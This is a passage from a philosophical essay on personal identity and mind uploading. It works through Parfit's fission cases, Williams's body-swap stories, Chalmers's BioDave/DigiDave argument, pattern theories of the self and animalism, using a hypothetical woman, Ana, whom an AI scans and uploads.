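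That compromise is hard to maintain. *On Parfit's view that we are not human beings* (Olson, 2015) tests it on a machine that copies the contents of one brain into another. Under the compromise, if the machine erases the original brain and copies its contents into one new brain, there is no answer about whether the new person is the original. If it copies them into two, neither new person is the original. So there would be no answer about whether Ana survived in Case A, but in Case C she definitely wouldn't be either upload. Copying a brain without erasing it does no more harm than an MRI scan, but on Parfit's formula it isn't definite that the person who walks out with the original brain is the person who walked in. Of the repairs Olson tries, the only one that avoids both this result and contradiction makes survival require enough of the same brain, and on that version Ana died in Case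 A.

### Williams's two stories

The most famous objection to the psychological criterion applies to all its versions, including the narrow one. *The Self and the Future* (Williams 1970) tells what seems to be the same story twice and reaches opposite conclusions. Here, Ana and another woman, Bea, replace Williams's characters A and B.

In the body-swap story, a machine exchanges all the information in Ana's and Bea's brains. Beforehand, the experimenter announces that he will give one of the two resulting people $100,000 and torture the other. He asks each woman to choose, selfishly, who should get the money and who should be tortured. Ana asks for the money to go to the person in Bea's body. If he tortures that person anyway, she will remember making Ana's choice and will complain that she made it to avoid being tortured. It is very natural to say that Ana has moved into Bea's body and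 has been unlucky.

In the torture story, a man tells Ana that he will torture her tomorrow, and she is terrified. He adds that she will have lost her memory by then, but she is still afraid, since people can wake from accidents with amnesia and in agony. He says that he will also change her character and give her false memories, which sounds like going mad before the torture and is worse. Then he explains that the false memories will match Bea's life, that he will copy them from Bea's brain, and finally that he will put Ana's memories into Bea. None of these steps seems to give Ana a reason to stop being afraid, but together they describe the body swap.

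Williams argues against the view that Ana escapes at the final step. That step affects only Bea, and the person in Ana's body is exactly the same with or without it. So if that person isn't Ana after the step, she wasn't Ana before it either. Ana must then have stopped existing at some earlier step, and it is hard to believe that amnesia ended her existence.

One reply is that somewhere in the middle it is undecidable whether the victim is Ana. Williams thought this might comfort an observer but would be useless to Ana, who couldn't work out what to feel, because either fear or indifference would require her to assume an answer about whether the pain will be hers. He ended by hesitantly recommending that someone in Ana's position pass the pain to the other body, but added that this "would be risky".

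Even if Williams is right, Ana may have survived in Case A. His torture story suggests that a person stays with her living brain whatever happens to her psychology, but in Case A no living brain remains. Some philosophers think that either physical or psychological continuity is enough when the other is missing. They could agree with Williams about the torture and still hold that Ana survives as the upload. To show that she died, Williams would also have to show that nobody can survive without their original brain or body, and fear of torture in that body doesn't establish this.

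Williams also allowed in passing that a device might store the information from a man's brain while doctors repaired or even renewed the brain, and then put the information back. He thought it would be exaggerated to insist that the man couldn't have his old memories afterwards. He thus conceded that a recording can preserve memory, though in his example the man keeps his body.

### How the story is told

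Parfit suggested that the torture story may beg the question. The man keeps saying "you", which assumes that the person in pain after the amnesia will still be Ana. Perhaps she stops existing when her memories go, and somebody new suffers in her body. Parfit thought Williams would reply that the assumption is overwhelmingly plausible, because it is hard to believe that Ana would stop existing when she lost her memories in the middle of the agony.

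Williams himself noticed that the body-swap story describes two people from the outside, while the torture story is told to one of them and barely mentions the other. Ninan (2021) reports in *Williams on the Self and the Future* that Carol Rovane and Tamar Szabó Gendler took the clash to show that people's judgements about such cases are unreliable, a worry that is relevant to later experiments with the public. Sider concluded, more radically, that there is no fact about whether identity follows the body or the psychology.

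Ninan thinks they all misread what the torture story supports, and he uses another story to show this. The man again says that he will torture you tomorrow. This time he adds that you will keep all your memories and your character, but will wake up in a strange body with a different brain after a procedure overnight. Fear is still the natural response. The procedure is the same as before, but now you fear for the person who will have your psychology in the new body.

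The two first-person stories include the same facts about bodies, brains and psychological links, and differ only about which of the resulting people is you. If both stories are possible, those facts don't determine who is who. Philosophers who hold the further-fact view believe this, because they think personal identity is something beyond all such facts. Being able to imagine both stories is only weak evidence that both are possible, so Ninan doesn't conclude that the further-fact view is right. But he does undermine the use of fear as evidence that people go where their bodies go.

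The AI could do the same to Ana before it scans her. It could tell her that she will wake up in 300 years and that somebody will then hurt her. Or it could tell her that the scanner will destroy her brain, and that in 300 years somebody will hurt a computer model with her memories. She would probably dread the pain much more after hearing the first version, although the machines would do the same things in both.

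## Teletransporters and duplicates

On the wide version of the psychological criterion, Ana survives in Case A as long as nobody else has an equal claim to be her. This condition hardly matters for someone with one living brain, but it becomes very important for a file, because anyone who can run Ana's file once can run it again the following year, or on a thousand machines at once. Most philosophical work on such competing claims started from stories about teleportation and brain surgery.

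### Two trips to Mars

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines travelling to Mars by Teletransporter. He presses a button and loses consciousness. A scanner records the exact state of every cell in his body, destroying the body in the process. It sends the record by radio to Mars, where a machine builds an exactly similar brain and body out of new matter. About an hour after Parfit pressed the button, somebody wakes up on Mars with all his memories and the shaving cut on his lip. Parfit calls this person his Replica. Some readers think the machine is just a fast way to travel, while others think Parfit dies when he presses the button and the man on Mars is someone else.

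In the second story, Parfit has made the trip many times. One day he presses the button and nothing seems to happen. An attendant explains that a new scanner records people without destroying them, and that if he waits an hour he can talk to himself on Mars. He then learns that the scanner has damaged his heart and that he will probably die within days. His Replica tries to console him, promising to care for his children and finish his book. Parfit calls this the Branch-Line Case, because the man on Earth is on a short side branch while the main line of his life continues on Mars. If the man on Earth pinches himself, the man on Mars feels nothing, so it seems clear that they are two people.

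Case A changes the first story by replacing the new body with a computer and the hour with 300 years. The computer matters because, as Chalmers points out, teletransportation preserves a person's physical organisation, while uploading preserves only the functional organisation, in a different material. Someone could therefore believe that people survive the trip to Mars but deny that Ana survives in Case A, perhaps because they doubt that a computer could be conscious.

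Case B is like the Branch-Line Case, except that Ana dies long before anyone runs her file, so she never meets the upload. Parfit mentions a version of his story with this timing and compares it to the case of the memory-erasing sleeping pill. If somebody runs Ana's file during her last week, she and the upload can talk, as Parfit and his Replica do.

### BioDave and DigiDave

Chalmers builds an argument for pessimism about uploading on a case of this kind, although his own instincts favour optimism. Yesterday a machine scanned Dave without harming him, and there are now two conscious beings, BioDave with the old brain and DigiDave on a computer. The argument has two premises:

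1. When the scan spares Dave's brain, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the scan spares the brain, he is not Dave when the scan destroys it either.
3. Therefore, when the scan destroys the brain, DigiDave is not Dave.

The first premise draws on the ordinary judgements that BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends, and that DigiDave has no such right to them, because BioDave is Dave. The second premise is plausible because in both cases the same kind of scan produces the same file, which runs on the same computer. It is hard to see how destroying a brain in another room could turn DigiDave into Dave.

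The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks that Ana survives in Case A has to reject one of them.

*Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* (Wiley, 2023) attacks a popular defence of the first premise. People imagine lying in the scanner and find it obvious that they would go on looking out of the same eyes while a copy woke up elsewhere. Wiley replies that this assumes the patient, Dave, will be the one with the old eyes. He also imagines reversing the experiences. The biological patient, BioDave, wears a virtual-reality headset and suddenly seems to be somewhere else, while the upload, DigiDave, wakes in what looks like the scanning room. If an unbroken view of the room made someone Dave, DigiDave would now be Dave and BioDave would be the copy. This is a good reply to people who rely on how the procedure would feel, but it doesn't answer those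 who think BioDave is Dave because he has Dave's brain.

### Dividing a brain

In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, Parfit describes a case he calls My Division, in which neither of two candidates has the better claim to be him. He first supposes that surgeons move his whole brain into the body of his identical twin, whose own brain is beyond repair. He thinks it is clear that he would wake up in his twin's body, just as a patient who receives a new heart is still the same patient. People have also survived strokes and injuries that put one hemisphere out of action, so Parfit concludes that he would survive if surgeons transplanted one hemisphere and destroyed the other. (He assumes that his hemispheres have the same abilities, which may be true of a few people.) Finally, he supposes that he is one of triplets and that surgeons put one hemisphere into each of his brothers' bodies. Two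 men wake up, each with Parfit's memories and character, and each believes that he is Parfit.

Call the two duplicates Lefty and Righty, and suppose that both are Parfit. Identity is symmetric and transitive, so Lefty must also be Righty. But Lefty may have a headache when Righty has none, and nobody can both have and lack a headache at the same time. Lefty and Righty are therefore two people, and at most one of them is Parfit.

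One could object that they are a single person with two bodies and a divided mind. Parfit replies that after many years the two might meet, fail to recognise each other and play tennis. It would be very strange to insist that one man was playing against himself.

If Lefty and Righty are two people, Parfit is only Lefty, only Righty, or neither. Nothing about the operation makes him one rather than the other. If he is neither, he has stopped existing because both transplants worked, even though he would have survived if one had failed. Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" He still thinks "neither" is the best description, and takes the case to show that identity is not what matters.

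The philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that such science fiction could reveal much, since people developed their words for ordinary circumstances. But part of the story has already happened, because surgeons treating severe epilepsy have cut the fibres that join the hemispheres, and in tests some of these patients seemed to have two separate streams of consciousness. Parfit concedes that nobody may ever be able to divide the lower brain without damaging it. That obstacle doesn't arise in Case C, where anyone with the file only needs to run it on two computers.

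There might still be a hidden fact that makes one of the two uploads Ana. In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Kent (2019) compares personal identity with fatherhood. Before anyone knew about DNA, people could reasonably have thought that being a child's father meant only acting as one and being accepted as one. Then they learned of a further fact, genetic parentage, that many people care about. Kent thinks scientists might similarly find a reason to identify a person with only one successor, even when several are functionally identical. He has no idea what the reason would be, and asking the uploads wouldn't help, since both would say they were Ana.

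### The no-branching condition

Philosophers call Parfit's requirement that there be no rival a no-branching condition. If the wide version includes this condition, Ana survives in Case A but not in Case C. An optimist who accepts the condition can reject Chalmers's second premise, because destroying the brain removes a rival.

The drawback is clearest if somebody runs the file during Ana's last week in Case B. Both the upload and the woman in the cell are then continuous with Ana as she was at the scan. On the wide version, neither is Ana. The woman in the cell is no longer the person who went into the scanner, even though nobody has touched her and she may not know that the upload exists. The narrow version avoids this because it doesn't count an upload as a rival, but on that version Ana also dies in Case A.

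The condition could also help criminals escape punishment. An upload that had committed a crime could save its current state and start a second copy from it. Under the condition, neither resulting upload would be the culprit, so it would be hard to justify punishing either. Parfit quotes the philosopher David Wiggins's remark that "a malefactor could scarcely evade responsibility by contriving his own fission". Parfit agrees, and holds that both successors can deserve punishment even though neither is the original person.

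### Whether X is Y should depend only on X and Y

Williams objected to the no-branching condition. He held that whether a future person is Ana must depend only on how that person is related to Ana, not on what happens to anyone else, and that it can't depend on anything trivial, because identity matters so much. Parfit gives a case in which the condition fails both requirements. Surgeons take the two halves of his brain to different wings of a hospital, where one half is to go into his brother Jack's body. Under the condition, if someone drops the other half on a concrete floor, Parfit wakes up in Jack's body. If surgeons successfully transplant the other half, he doesn't wake up in Jack's body, though nothing in Jack's room is different.

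Williams's principle, applied strictly, also threatens Ana's survival in Case A. Suppose the two computers in Case C are in Oslo and Lima. The Oslo upload isn't Ana, because the Lima upload has an equal claim and they can't both be her. If nobody had ever switched on the Lima machine, the Oslo upload would still have come from the same scan and the same file. That situation is Case A, and if only the upload's own relation to Ana counts, it isn't Ana there either. Williams argued in this way about Replicas. Unlike Chalmers's first premise, the argument doesn't assume that having the original brain gives anyone a better claim. It requires only that somebody could make a second copy, not that anybody does.

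But the same reasoning leads to a conclusion that hardly anyone would accept. Suppose a stroke destroys one of a woman's hemispheres and she recovers with the other. If surgeons had moved the first hemisphere into another body before the stroke destroyed it, there would have been two equally good candidates for being the original woman, and neither would have been her. The person with the remaining hemisphere is related to the original woman in the same way in both cases, so by Williams's principle the woman didn't survive her stroke.

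Williams thought that bodies were different. If a man split in two like an amoeba, anyone who traced his body's history would find the split. But someone could trace every link between Parfit and the Replica on Mars without discovering another Replica near Jupiter. This is a real difference, but it doesn't deal with the hospital case, where the identity of the patient in Jack's body still depends on events in another wing. Williams could say instead that a survivor must have more than half of the original brain, since two people can't both have that. But then a few cells could decide whether someone lived or died. A patient left with slightly less than half a working brain would also count as a new person, even if her mental life was unaffected.

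The principle is a weaker objection to uploading than it first appears, because brain-based theories also have trouble with it. It is still a reason to look for an account of duplicates in which Ana's survival doesn't depend on a distant machine.

### Closest continuers

According to Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory, a person continues as whichever later being is most closely related to her, provided that the relation is close enough. *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?* (Brown, 2024), a master's thesis, defends the theory and measures closeness by a "basket" of psychological, biological and spatiotemporal connections. BioDave has more of these connections than DigiDave, so BioDave is Dave. If the scan destroys the brain, DigiDave is the closest continuer left, so he is Dave instead. The theory therefore rejects Chalmers's second premise but agrees with the common judgement behind the first.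 It also implies that the woman in the cell is still Ana, because she is a closer continuer of Ana than any upload.

Being the closest continuer, like being the tallest person in a room, depends on who else is there. The theory therefore violates Williams's principle by design, and Chalmers notes that some people will find it unacceptable for their survival to depend on such outside facts. Brown admits that the theory is arbitrary but thinks its conclusions make up for this.

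Those verdicts are less clear in Case B. While Ana is alive, she is her own closest continuer. After 300 years she is dead and the upload has no living competitor. If the theory compares only candidates that exist at the same time, the upload is now Ana, with a week missing from her memory. By killing Ana, the AI would then have made it possible for her to survive as the upload. If the theory compares all candidates who ever exist, the woman who died in the cell was the closer continuer, and the upload is someone else.

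Ties are a worse problem for the closest-continuer view. Brown suggests that if surgeons divided a person's brain, the person might go with the left hemisphere, which contributes most to language and logical reasoning. But Parfit stipulated that his hemispheres were alike, so Brown's suggestion changes Parfit's example. It also doesn't help in Case C, where both uploads come from the same file. If neither upload is closer to Ana, she has no closest continuer, and the view implies that she is dead because her file was run twice.

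### Two people in one body

David Lewis proposed that two people shared Parfit's body before the operation. On this view, a person is a whole life stretched out in time. Lefty and Righty shared the same body and thoughts until the surgeons separated them, as two roads can share the same tarmac before they fork. They were always two different people, so the view is consistent with the logic of identity.

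If psychological continuity through a file is enough for a person to survive, then two people were in the scanner in Case C, and each wakes up on a separate computer. In Case B, one of the two dies after a week and the other wakes up 300 years later. On this view, nobody stops existing because of what happens on another machine, and Chalmers's argument goes wrong at the start because "Dave" was the name of two people.

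On this proposal, however, the number of people in the scanner depends on what somebody does three centuries later. There was one person if the archive runs the file once, but a thousand, all sharing one brain and the same thoughts, if it runs the file a thousand times. When Ana wonders whether she will wake up in Oslo or Lima, her question has no single answer, because one of the people asking it will wake up in Oslo and another in Lima. Parfit calls the proposal elegant and ingenious but thinks it distorts the concept of a person too much.

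### Branching identity

Michael Cerullo and Keith Wiley hold that there is only one person in the scanner and that she continues as both uploads. According to Brown, Cerullo argues that traditional theories can't accommodate uploading, so people should accept that identity can branch. Wiley compares the process to cell division, in which both resulting cells descend equally from the first and neither is the original.

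Wiley makes this consistent by treating personal identity as a relation that points only backwards. The Oslo upload was Ana, and so was the Lima upload. Neither statement can be reversed to give, for example, "Ana is the Lima upload", so the two can't be combined to prove that one upload is the other. On this understanding, DigiDave was Dave just as much as BioDave was, and the first premise of Chalmers's argument is false.

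Wiley accepts that a relation that runs in only one direction isn't numerical identity, but he says that personal identity was never the strict relation that mathematicians use. He therefore hasn't shown that Ana survives in the strict sense. Brown objects that if anything is fundamental to the idea of being a particular person, it is that there is only one of her. The reply Chalmers thinks best for an optimist is close to Wiley's view but gives up the word "identity". On this reply, Dave survives in a looser sense as both BioDave and DigiDave, and this kind of survival is what matters. Chalmers sees that this raises awkward questions about whether DigiDave has the same rights as BioDave, including to the same possessions.

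Wiley says that asking who you will become is "essentially a nonsense question", and that people should instead ask who will look back on having been them. During her last week in Case B, Ana badly wants to know whether she will wake up. If she asks Wiley's question instead, the answer is bleak, because nobody will look back on having been the woman in the cell. The upload will look back on having been Ana in the scanner.

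### A second run of Ana's file

Suppose the AI has destroyed Ana's brain, as in Case A, and the Oslo machine starts running her file after 300 years. If the Lima machine runs the file too, does that affect the Oslo upload's claim to be Ana?

If both machines start at the same moment, the no-branching condition implies that Ana is neither upload, and so does the closest-continuer theory unless something breaks the tie. Lewis's view is that each upload is one of the people who lay in the scanner, while Wiley's is that both were Ana. The uploads needn't ever differ in what they think. Kent describes isolated emulations that receive the same inputs, including the same supposedly random numbers, and so live the same life in step. The headache argument couldn't distinguish such a pair, but someone could switch off the Lima machine and leave the Oslo one running, which suggests that there are still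 two. Wiley would say that they are two instances of one person until something makes them diverge.

If the Lima machine starts the original file after the Oslo upload has been running for ten years, does the Oslo upload lose its identity? Parfit describes the same situation with Replicas, in which his Replica is living on Mars when scientists on Io, a moon of Jupiter, make another from the same record. On the wide criterion with the no-branching condition, Parfit stops existing when the second Replica wakes up, and a new person begins to exist in his brain and body on Mars. The people around him notice nothing. Similarly, even if Ana were in the middle of a sentence in Oslo, she would stop existing when the Lima upload started, and a new person would continue in her place.

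Someone could avoid this by saying that the Oslo upload was never Ana, because a rival was going to appear. But then nobody could know whether Ana had survived until the last copy of her file was gone. Both answers are hard to believe. The Oslo upload's memories, program and hardware are exactly as they would have been if Lima had stayed switched off. This is a strong reason to reject the no-branching condition as an account of survival.

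On the closest-continuer theory, the answer depends on the point from which closeness is measured. On the invented figures used earlier for Ana's psychological connections, after ten years the Oslo upload has about 349 direct connections to Ana as she was at the scan, while the new Lima upload has about 1,000. If these connections decide the matter, the Lima upload is Ana and the Oslo upload no longer is. A defender can reply that the theory should be applied from one moment to the next. Once the Oslo upload is Ana, its next moment is far closer to her than anything in Lima, so it remains Ana. This is the most natural answer for someone who wants to keep strict identity, and it means that the second run is a new person who remembers Ana's life. But it also means that a one-second head start can decide whether Ana survives. She survives in Oslo if the machine there starts one second before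 the one in Lima, but she doesn't survive at all if they start together.

Suppose that the AI deletes the Oslo upload after ten years and only then starts the original file in Lima. The proof about Lefty and Righty doesn't apply, because it depends on two people differing at the same time. One person can have a headache in one decade and none in the next. So we can consistently say that Ana lived in Oslo for ten years, stopped, and woke up in Lima with no memory of those years. A no-branching condition allows this if it forbids only simultaneous rivals, but not if it forbids any second successor. Wiley would deny that the Lima upload was ever the Oslo upload, since it can't look back on any of that decade, though he would say that both were Ana.

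Consistency is a low standard, and the Oslo upload could reasonably fear deletion. Nothing she learned or came to care about in ten years will reach Lima. In the Branch-Line Case, Parfit says he would have to direct his concern back to the point of division and then forward along the other line. He finds this reasonable when the overlap has lasted ten minutes, but not when a Replica has lived a separate life for forty years. The Oslo and Lima runs don't overlap, but the Oslo upload would likewise have to direct her concern back across ten years of her own life.

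An archive could avoid most of this loss by saving the running upload every night and starting the latest save after a deletion. Parfit similarly imagines people who replace their bodies every year and have a machine record their brains and bodies every day in case of accidents. If the Oslo upload was Ana, restarting from last night's save would be much the same as Case B, except that she would lose a day instead of a week. Someone who accepts the wide version, and doesn't count the lost day as a rival, can say that she survives the deletion. The original file would still be in the archive, and anyone could start it the next morning.

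## The person as a pattern of information

When an archive restarts Ana from last night's save, only information carries over. Her brain is gone, and the new machine may be on another continent. This leads some people to the pattern view, which holds that a person is, or is preserved by, a structure of information that different materials can carry, and that Ana was therefore never the brain or the machine.

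In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1986) contrasted "body identity", the view that a person is the stuff of a particular body, with "pattern identity", the view that the essence of a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body. "If the process is preserved, I am preserved," he wrote. "The rest is mere jelly." The futurist Ray Kurzweil, quoted in Olson's *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, gave the usual argument for pattern identity, which is that living things constantly exchange matter with their surroundings, so what lasts must be the arrangement, like the shape water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation* argues the same way.

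The turnover of atoms shows that Ana isn't a fixed collection of atoms, but it doesn't show that she is information. Her liver lasts through the same turnover, and nobody concludes that it is information. Olson accepts that a material thing can eventually exchange all its matter, but not all at once.

### Three views with one name

People who say "I am my pattern" can mean different things. On what I'll call the abstract view, Ana is a pattern in the way *Hamlet* is a sequence of words. Several things can carry the pattern at once, and she isn't any of them. Wiley holds a view of this kind, comparing personal identity to a Platonic type, an abstraction without a location, which brains and computers can instantiate but don't contain.

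On the concrete view, Ana is a particular thing with a place and a history, and she lasts as long as something carries on her pattern. Kurzweil's stream fits this view better, since the ripples behind a rock are in one place and stop when the stream dries up. Gäb's *Should You Upload Your Mind?* describes the hope this view offers a dying patient, that of existing for as long as the computation can continue in some medium. The philosopher Susan Schneider discusses a similar position under the name "patternism", which a review of her book *Artificial You* in The Philosophers' Magazine defines as a computational theory of mind combined with psychological continuity.

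On the practical view, preserving the pattern gives Ana what she cares about in survival, whether or not the upload is Ana. Olson expects uploading enthusiasts to fall back on this view if their claims about identity fail.

Moravec sometimes treated the pattern as concrete and sometimes as abstract. He described his pattern travelling "continuously" along a transmitter's beam, which only something with a location can do, but he also called the mind "ultimately a mathematical abstraction".

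### Types and tokens

The philosopher Mark Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, combines the abstract and practical views. He borrows Charles Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. Peirce noted that a page of English contains about twenty tokens of the word "the", all of them instances of a single word, the type. Shakespeare's manuscript of *Hamlet* was a token and has disappeared, but people still read the play because it is a type.

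Walker thinks that talk of personal identity is ambiguous in the same way. If a scanner destroys Ana and somebody makes a thousand replicas of her, one token has gone, a thousand new tokens exist, and the type has survived. He uses this against the argument that a thousand replicas can't all preserve one person because they are numerically different. A thousand paperback copies of *Hamlet* are also numerically different, and all of them preserve the play. He says that anyone who insists that people must survive as tokens is assuming what they need to prove.

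Walker also needs a reason to think that people are like plays. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, points out that a novelist would be content with a reprint if the first copies of her book perished, but a painter whose canvas burned wouldn't be content with a reproduction. Ana might be more like the painting than the novel.

Walker's best evidence that she isn't comes from an imaginary choice. Within twelve hours, a stroke will damage your memory and intelligence. Aliens can't prevent it, but they can make a replica of you with healthy arteries, on condition that only one body survives. To rule out noble motives, Walker stipulates that you are choosing selfishly and would prefer life after the stroke to death. Most people he asked would rather the replica survived. This informal poll is weak evidence, and it supports the practical view more than the abstract one, since people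 could prefer the replica without believing they are types. Walker thinks the choice involves a real loss, because the original token dies. He argues that immortality and a better mind could be worth this loss, but Ana was healthy and never agreed to the exchange.

### A duplicate that arises by chance

Even the widest version of Parfit's psychological criterion requires a cause of some kind. The abstract view doesn't.

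Suppose the AI deletes Ana's file, and 300 years later a faulty memory bank in another galaxy fills by chance with exactly the same data. If somebody runs the data, the emulation will ask about Ana's sister. It won't even quasi-remember her, because nothing in Ana's life caused its apparent memories. On the abstract view, the emulation is still Ana, just as a monkey that typed the text of *Hamlet* by chance would have produced a copy of the play.

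The same reasoning implies that if someone killed Chalmers and spared his imaginary twin, Chalmers would still be alive, although such a twin is extremely unlikely to exist. Moravec accepted a similar result for copies that had not yet diverged. He thought that if a transmitter produces two copies of a traveller and someone kills one immediately, the traveller still exists in the other, and every thought she might have had is still possible.

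Someone who holds the concrete view can avoid this by requiring the earlier carrier to produce the later one. But their view is then very close to the wide version of the psychological criterion, and it has the same problem when more than one later candidate qualifies as the original person.

### Whether a pattern can think

Olson's main objection to the abstract view is short:

1. An abstract pattern never changes in itself.
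2. Ana changes, since she is sometimes awake and sometimes asleep.
3. Therefore Ana is not an abstract pattern.

A pattern itself can't change. If someone rearranges a square of chairs into a circle, the chairs have a new pattern, but the square pattern hasn't become round. Thinking involves change, so a pattern can't think. If patterns are like numbers, they can't die either. Moravec's answer on death was that a message lasts only until the last written version is gone and nobody remembers enough to reconstruct it. He therefore held that a person isn't dead "until the last copy is erased".

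Goldwater suggests two replies to the objection that patterns cannot change or think. First, authors revise novels and composers rework symphonies, so perhaps some abstract objects do change. Second, even if patterns do nothing themselves, "Ana is thinking" could be indirectly true because the thing that carries her pattern is thinking. Similarly, someone who believes that she is an immaterial soul can still say "I run fast", although strictly only her body runs.

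Both replies raise problems. A novel that survives revision must be more than its exact text, because removing even a comma changes the text. It may be a work with a particular history of drafts. If Ana is like that, her causal history matters after all, and the chance duplicate isn't Ana. The comparison with running implies that her brain or computer does the thinking and feels the pain, while Ana feels it only in a loose sense. This conflicts with her fear of torture, because she fears being the thing that feels the pain.

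Olson also asks which pattern a person would be. A person's body has countless patterns, including the position of the limbs and the flow of food through the gut. If having the right pattern makes something conscious, then the body is conscious, and nobody can upload a body. Goldwater replies that material things raise the same kind of puzzle, because any object overlaps with candidates that differ from it by a single atom. This reply deals with nearly identical patterns, such as *Moby-Dick* with one comma missing, but it doesn't explain why the thinker should be the pattern rather than the body that has it.

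### One person in two places

If Ana is a pattern, she is wherever something carries that pattern. In Case C, computers in Oslo and Lima both carry it, so one person is in two places.

Olson grants that this would solve the logical problem of fission, because two instances of one pattern needn't be identical with each other. He illustrates the view with two societies that own a scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The British society wants to question a replica about his philosophy, because it fears that questioning the man himself would traumatise him. The Austrian society wants the real Wittgenstein, to attract foreign visitors. Both would have to do the same thing with the scan, and on the abstract view both would get Wittgenstein himself, so the British precaution would be useless. A pattern theorist can accept this, because a new printing of *Hamlet* also gives us the play itself, not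 a replica of it.

A headache felt only in Oslo is a harder case for the pattern theorist, who could say that Ana has a headache in Oslo and none in Lima, as *Hamlet* may have a coffee stain in one copy and none in another. Moravec instead thought that the copies would become two people as they diverged, and that anyone who killed one after a year would be "the murderer of a unique human being".

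### A pattern that changes every day

If a year of separate experience can turn copies into different people, it is hard to see why a year of ordinary life doesn't turn Ana into someone else:

1. If Ana is an exact pattern, nothing with a different pattern is Ana.
2. Ana's pattern changes whenever she learns or forgets something.
3. Therefore, if Ana is an exact pattern, she lasts only until she next learns or forgets something.

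Moravec came close to accepting this. He described a backup tape as containing "a slightly different person" and wrote that all development could be seen as "incremental death and new birth", but most people who want to survive by uploading hope for more than that.

A pattern theorist could instead identify Ana with a looser pattern of only her lasting features, which would have to fit her at both twenty and forty but exclude everybody else. In the invented figures used earlier, only 122 of about 1,000 direct connections survive those twenty years. If that is enough for her to remain the same person, the AI could discard most of what made her distinctive at forty and still preserve her.

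The pattern could instead be Ana's whole life, including all its changes. But the Oslo and Lima lives have different endings, so they are different patterns, and two people must have been in the scanner, which is Lewis's view again. The most promising repair is to link each momentary pattern to the next in a chain, which allows Ana to change. If each pattern must help cause the next, this is the same as psychological continuity. If no causal link is needed, the duplicate in the other galaxy could be the next pattern in the chain.

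### Faxing a mind

As a child, Goldwater couldn't understand how his father's fax machine sent paper down a telephone line, or why the paper was still there afterwards. In fact the machine sends instructions for marking a different sheet. Goldwater argues that uploading works in the same way:

1. Uploading sends information from one thing to another.
2. Sending information can reproduce an abstract object, such as a text, in a new place, but it can't move a concrete object there.
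3. Therefore uploading can preserve a mind only if the mind is an abstract object.

Goldwater takes no position on whether minds are abstract, so he doesn't conclude that uploading is impossible. Anyone who accepts Olson's argument that people can't be abstract can add that premise and draw the conclusion. Goldwater does argue that uploading is incompatible with the leading theories of personal identity, including Locke's, because they all treat people as concrete. In Locke's example, the prince's soul carries his memories into the cobbler's body, whereas a scan sends only the information in them.

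Chalmers defends uploading without treating minds as abstract. He argues that a person would survive the gradual replacement of her neurons, and therefore instant uploading too. Goldwater replies that gradual replacement isn't uploading, just as replacing the fibres of a sheet of paper one by one isn't faxing it. Goldwater is right that the procedures differ, but he still has to show that the difference affects survival.

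The best reply for the concrete view is that some concrete things can continue through a transfer of information. Two chess players may stop for the night, write down the position and finish on another board in another town. They have played one particular game, with a date and a result, and the note was enough to continue it. Moravec described computers in which a running process moves from one processor to another mid-calculation. If Ana is more like the game than the board, an accurate scan might allow her to continue too. But the players' note could also be used to set up two boards, so the problem of rivals remains. Olson would add that Ana is a material thing, and material things can't be sent as information.

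### What an uploaded person could be

In *Personal Ontology and Life after Death, Part 2*, Brenner (2024) considers five accounts of what an upload might be. It could be an immaterial soul, a computer or part of one, a pattern, or a simulated object, or there could be no self at all. He finds problems with every account.

A file can at least carry a pattern of information. Other views of what Ana or her upload is have problems that are easy to see in Case A. If the upload is the computer, it was made long after Ana's childhood, so it can't be Ana. If Ana is a soul, a brain scan would miss her, as Walker points out. If there are no selves, she doesn't survive uploading, but she doesn't survive a night's sleep either. If the upload is a simulated object, we still don't know whether a simulated woman is a woman or is more like simulated rain, which isn't rain.

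Brenner also objects that copying information about Ana into a computer doesn't seem like the sort of process that would move her there. He says in the *Introduction* to his book that this should worry people whichever account of human beings is correct. Wiley can reply that personal identity has no location, so nothing has to move, just as a printer in Lima can reproduce *Hamlet* without taking it away from Oslo. This is a good reply if Ana is abstract, but it doesn't help anyone who thinks she is a concrete thing.

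### Ana's file and its carriers

In Case A, the abstract view implies that Ana exists and the computer carries her. On the concrete view, the upload is Ana if the computer continues what her brain was doing and a person can survive a 300-year gap. On the practical view, she gets what she cares about even if the upload is someone else. Gäb would disagree, because something could be exactly like him without being him, and he cares about whether he himself will still be there.

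In Case C, on the abstract view, there is one Ana with two carriers, at least until the carriers diverge. On the concrete view, two things in separate places can't be one thing, so its defenders need a rule for cases with rival candidates for being Ana. On the practical view, the second upload takes nothing away from what the first one gives her.

The views differ most in Case E. On the abstract view, Ana exists while her file is unread, just as an unread manuscript still contains a novel, although nobody is thinking her thoughts. On the concrete view, the file records her pattern but doesn't carry on the activity. On the practical view, the file could still give her what she wanted from staying alive, but it isn't doing so yet.

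Moravec saw that the abstract view might go further. He imagined a person described in a book and asked whether she needed hardware at all, since her future experiences might already be implicit in the description. He wondered whether this "mere mathematical existence" would feel the same to her as being simulated, but didn't answer the question. If it would, running Ana's file would give her nothing new. Neither would scanning her, because the mathematics doesn't depend on anyone having written it down. The AI could then delete every file in its archive without killing anybody. A pattern theorist can avoid that conclusion by saying that a person needs a working carrier, but then Ana doesn't exist in Case E.

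## Animals, brains and the biological view

Animalism offers a more ordinary account of what Ana is. It holds that she is the organism in the scanner, which has a pulse and a body temperature and was once an embryo. Olson (2003), in *An Argument for Animalism*, means this as strict numerical identity. Ana and the animal are one thing, rather than a person who has an animal body or lives inside one, so neither can outlast the other.

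Olson guesses that nine in ten philosophers writing about personal identity reject animalism or say things that rule it out. He thinks they have asked how people persist without first asking what people are. He applies animalism only to human people, and allows that gods or intelligent robots could be people without being animals. An animalist can therefore accept that Ana's upload is a conscious person, and deny only that it is Ana.

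### The thinking animal

Olson's main argument is about whoever is reading it:

1. There is a human animal sitting in your chair.
2. That animal is thinking.
3. You are the only thinking being sitting in your chair.
4. Therefore you are that animal.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so an opponent has to reject one of them. Few opponents reject the first one, because if any human animals exist, one is in the chair.

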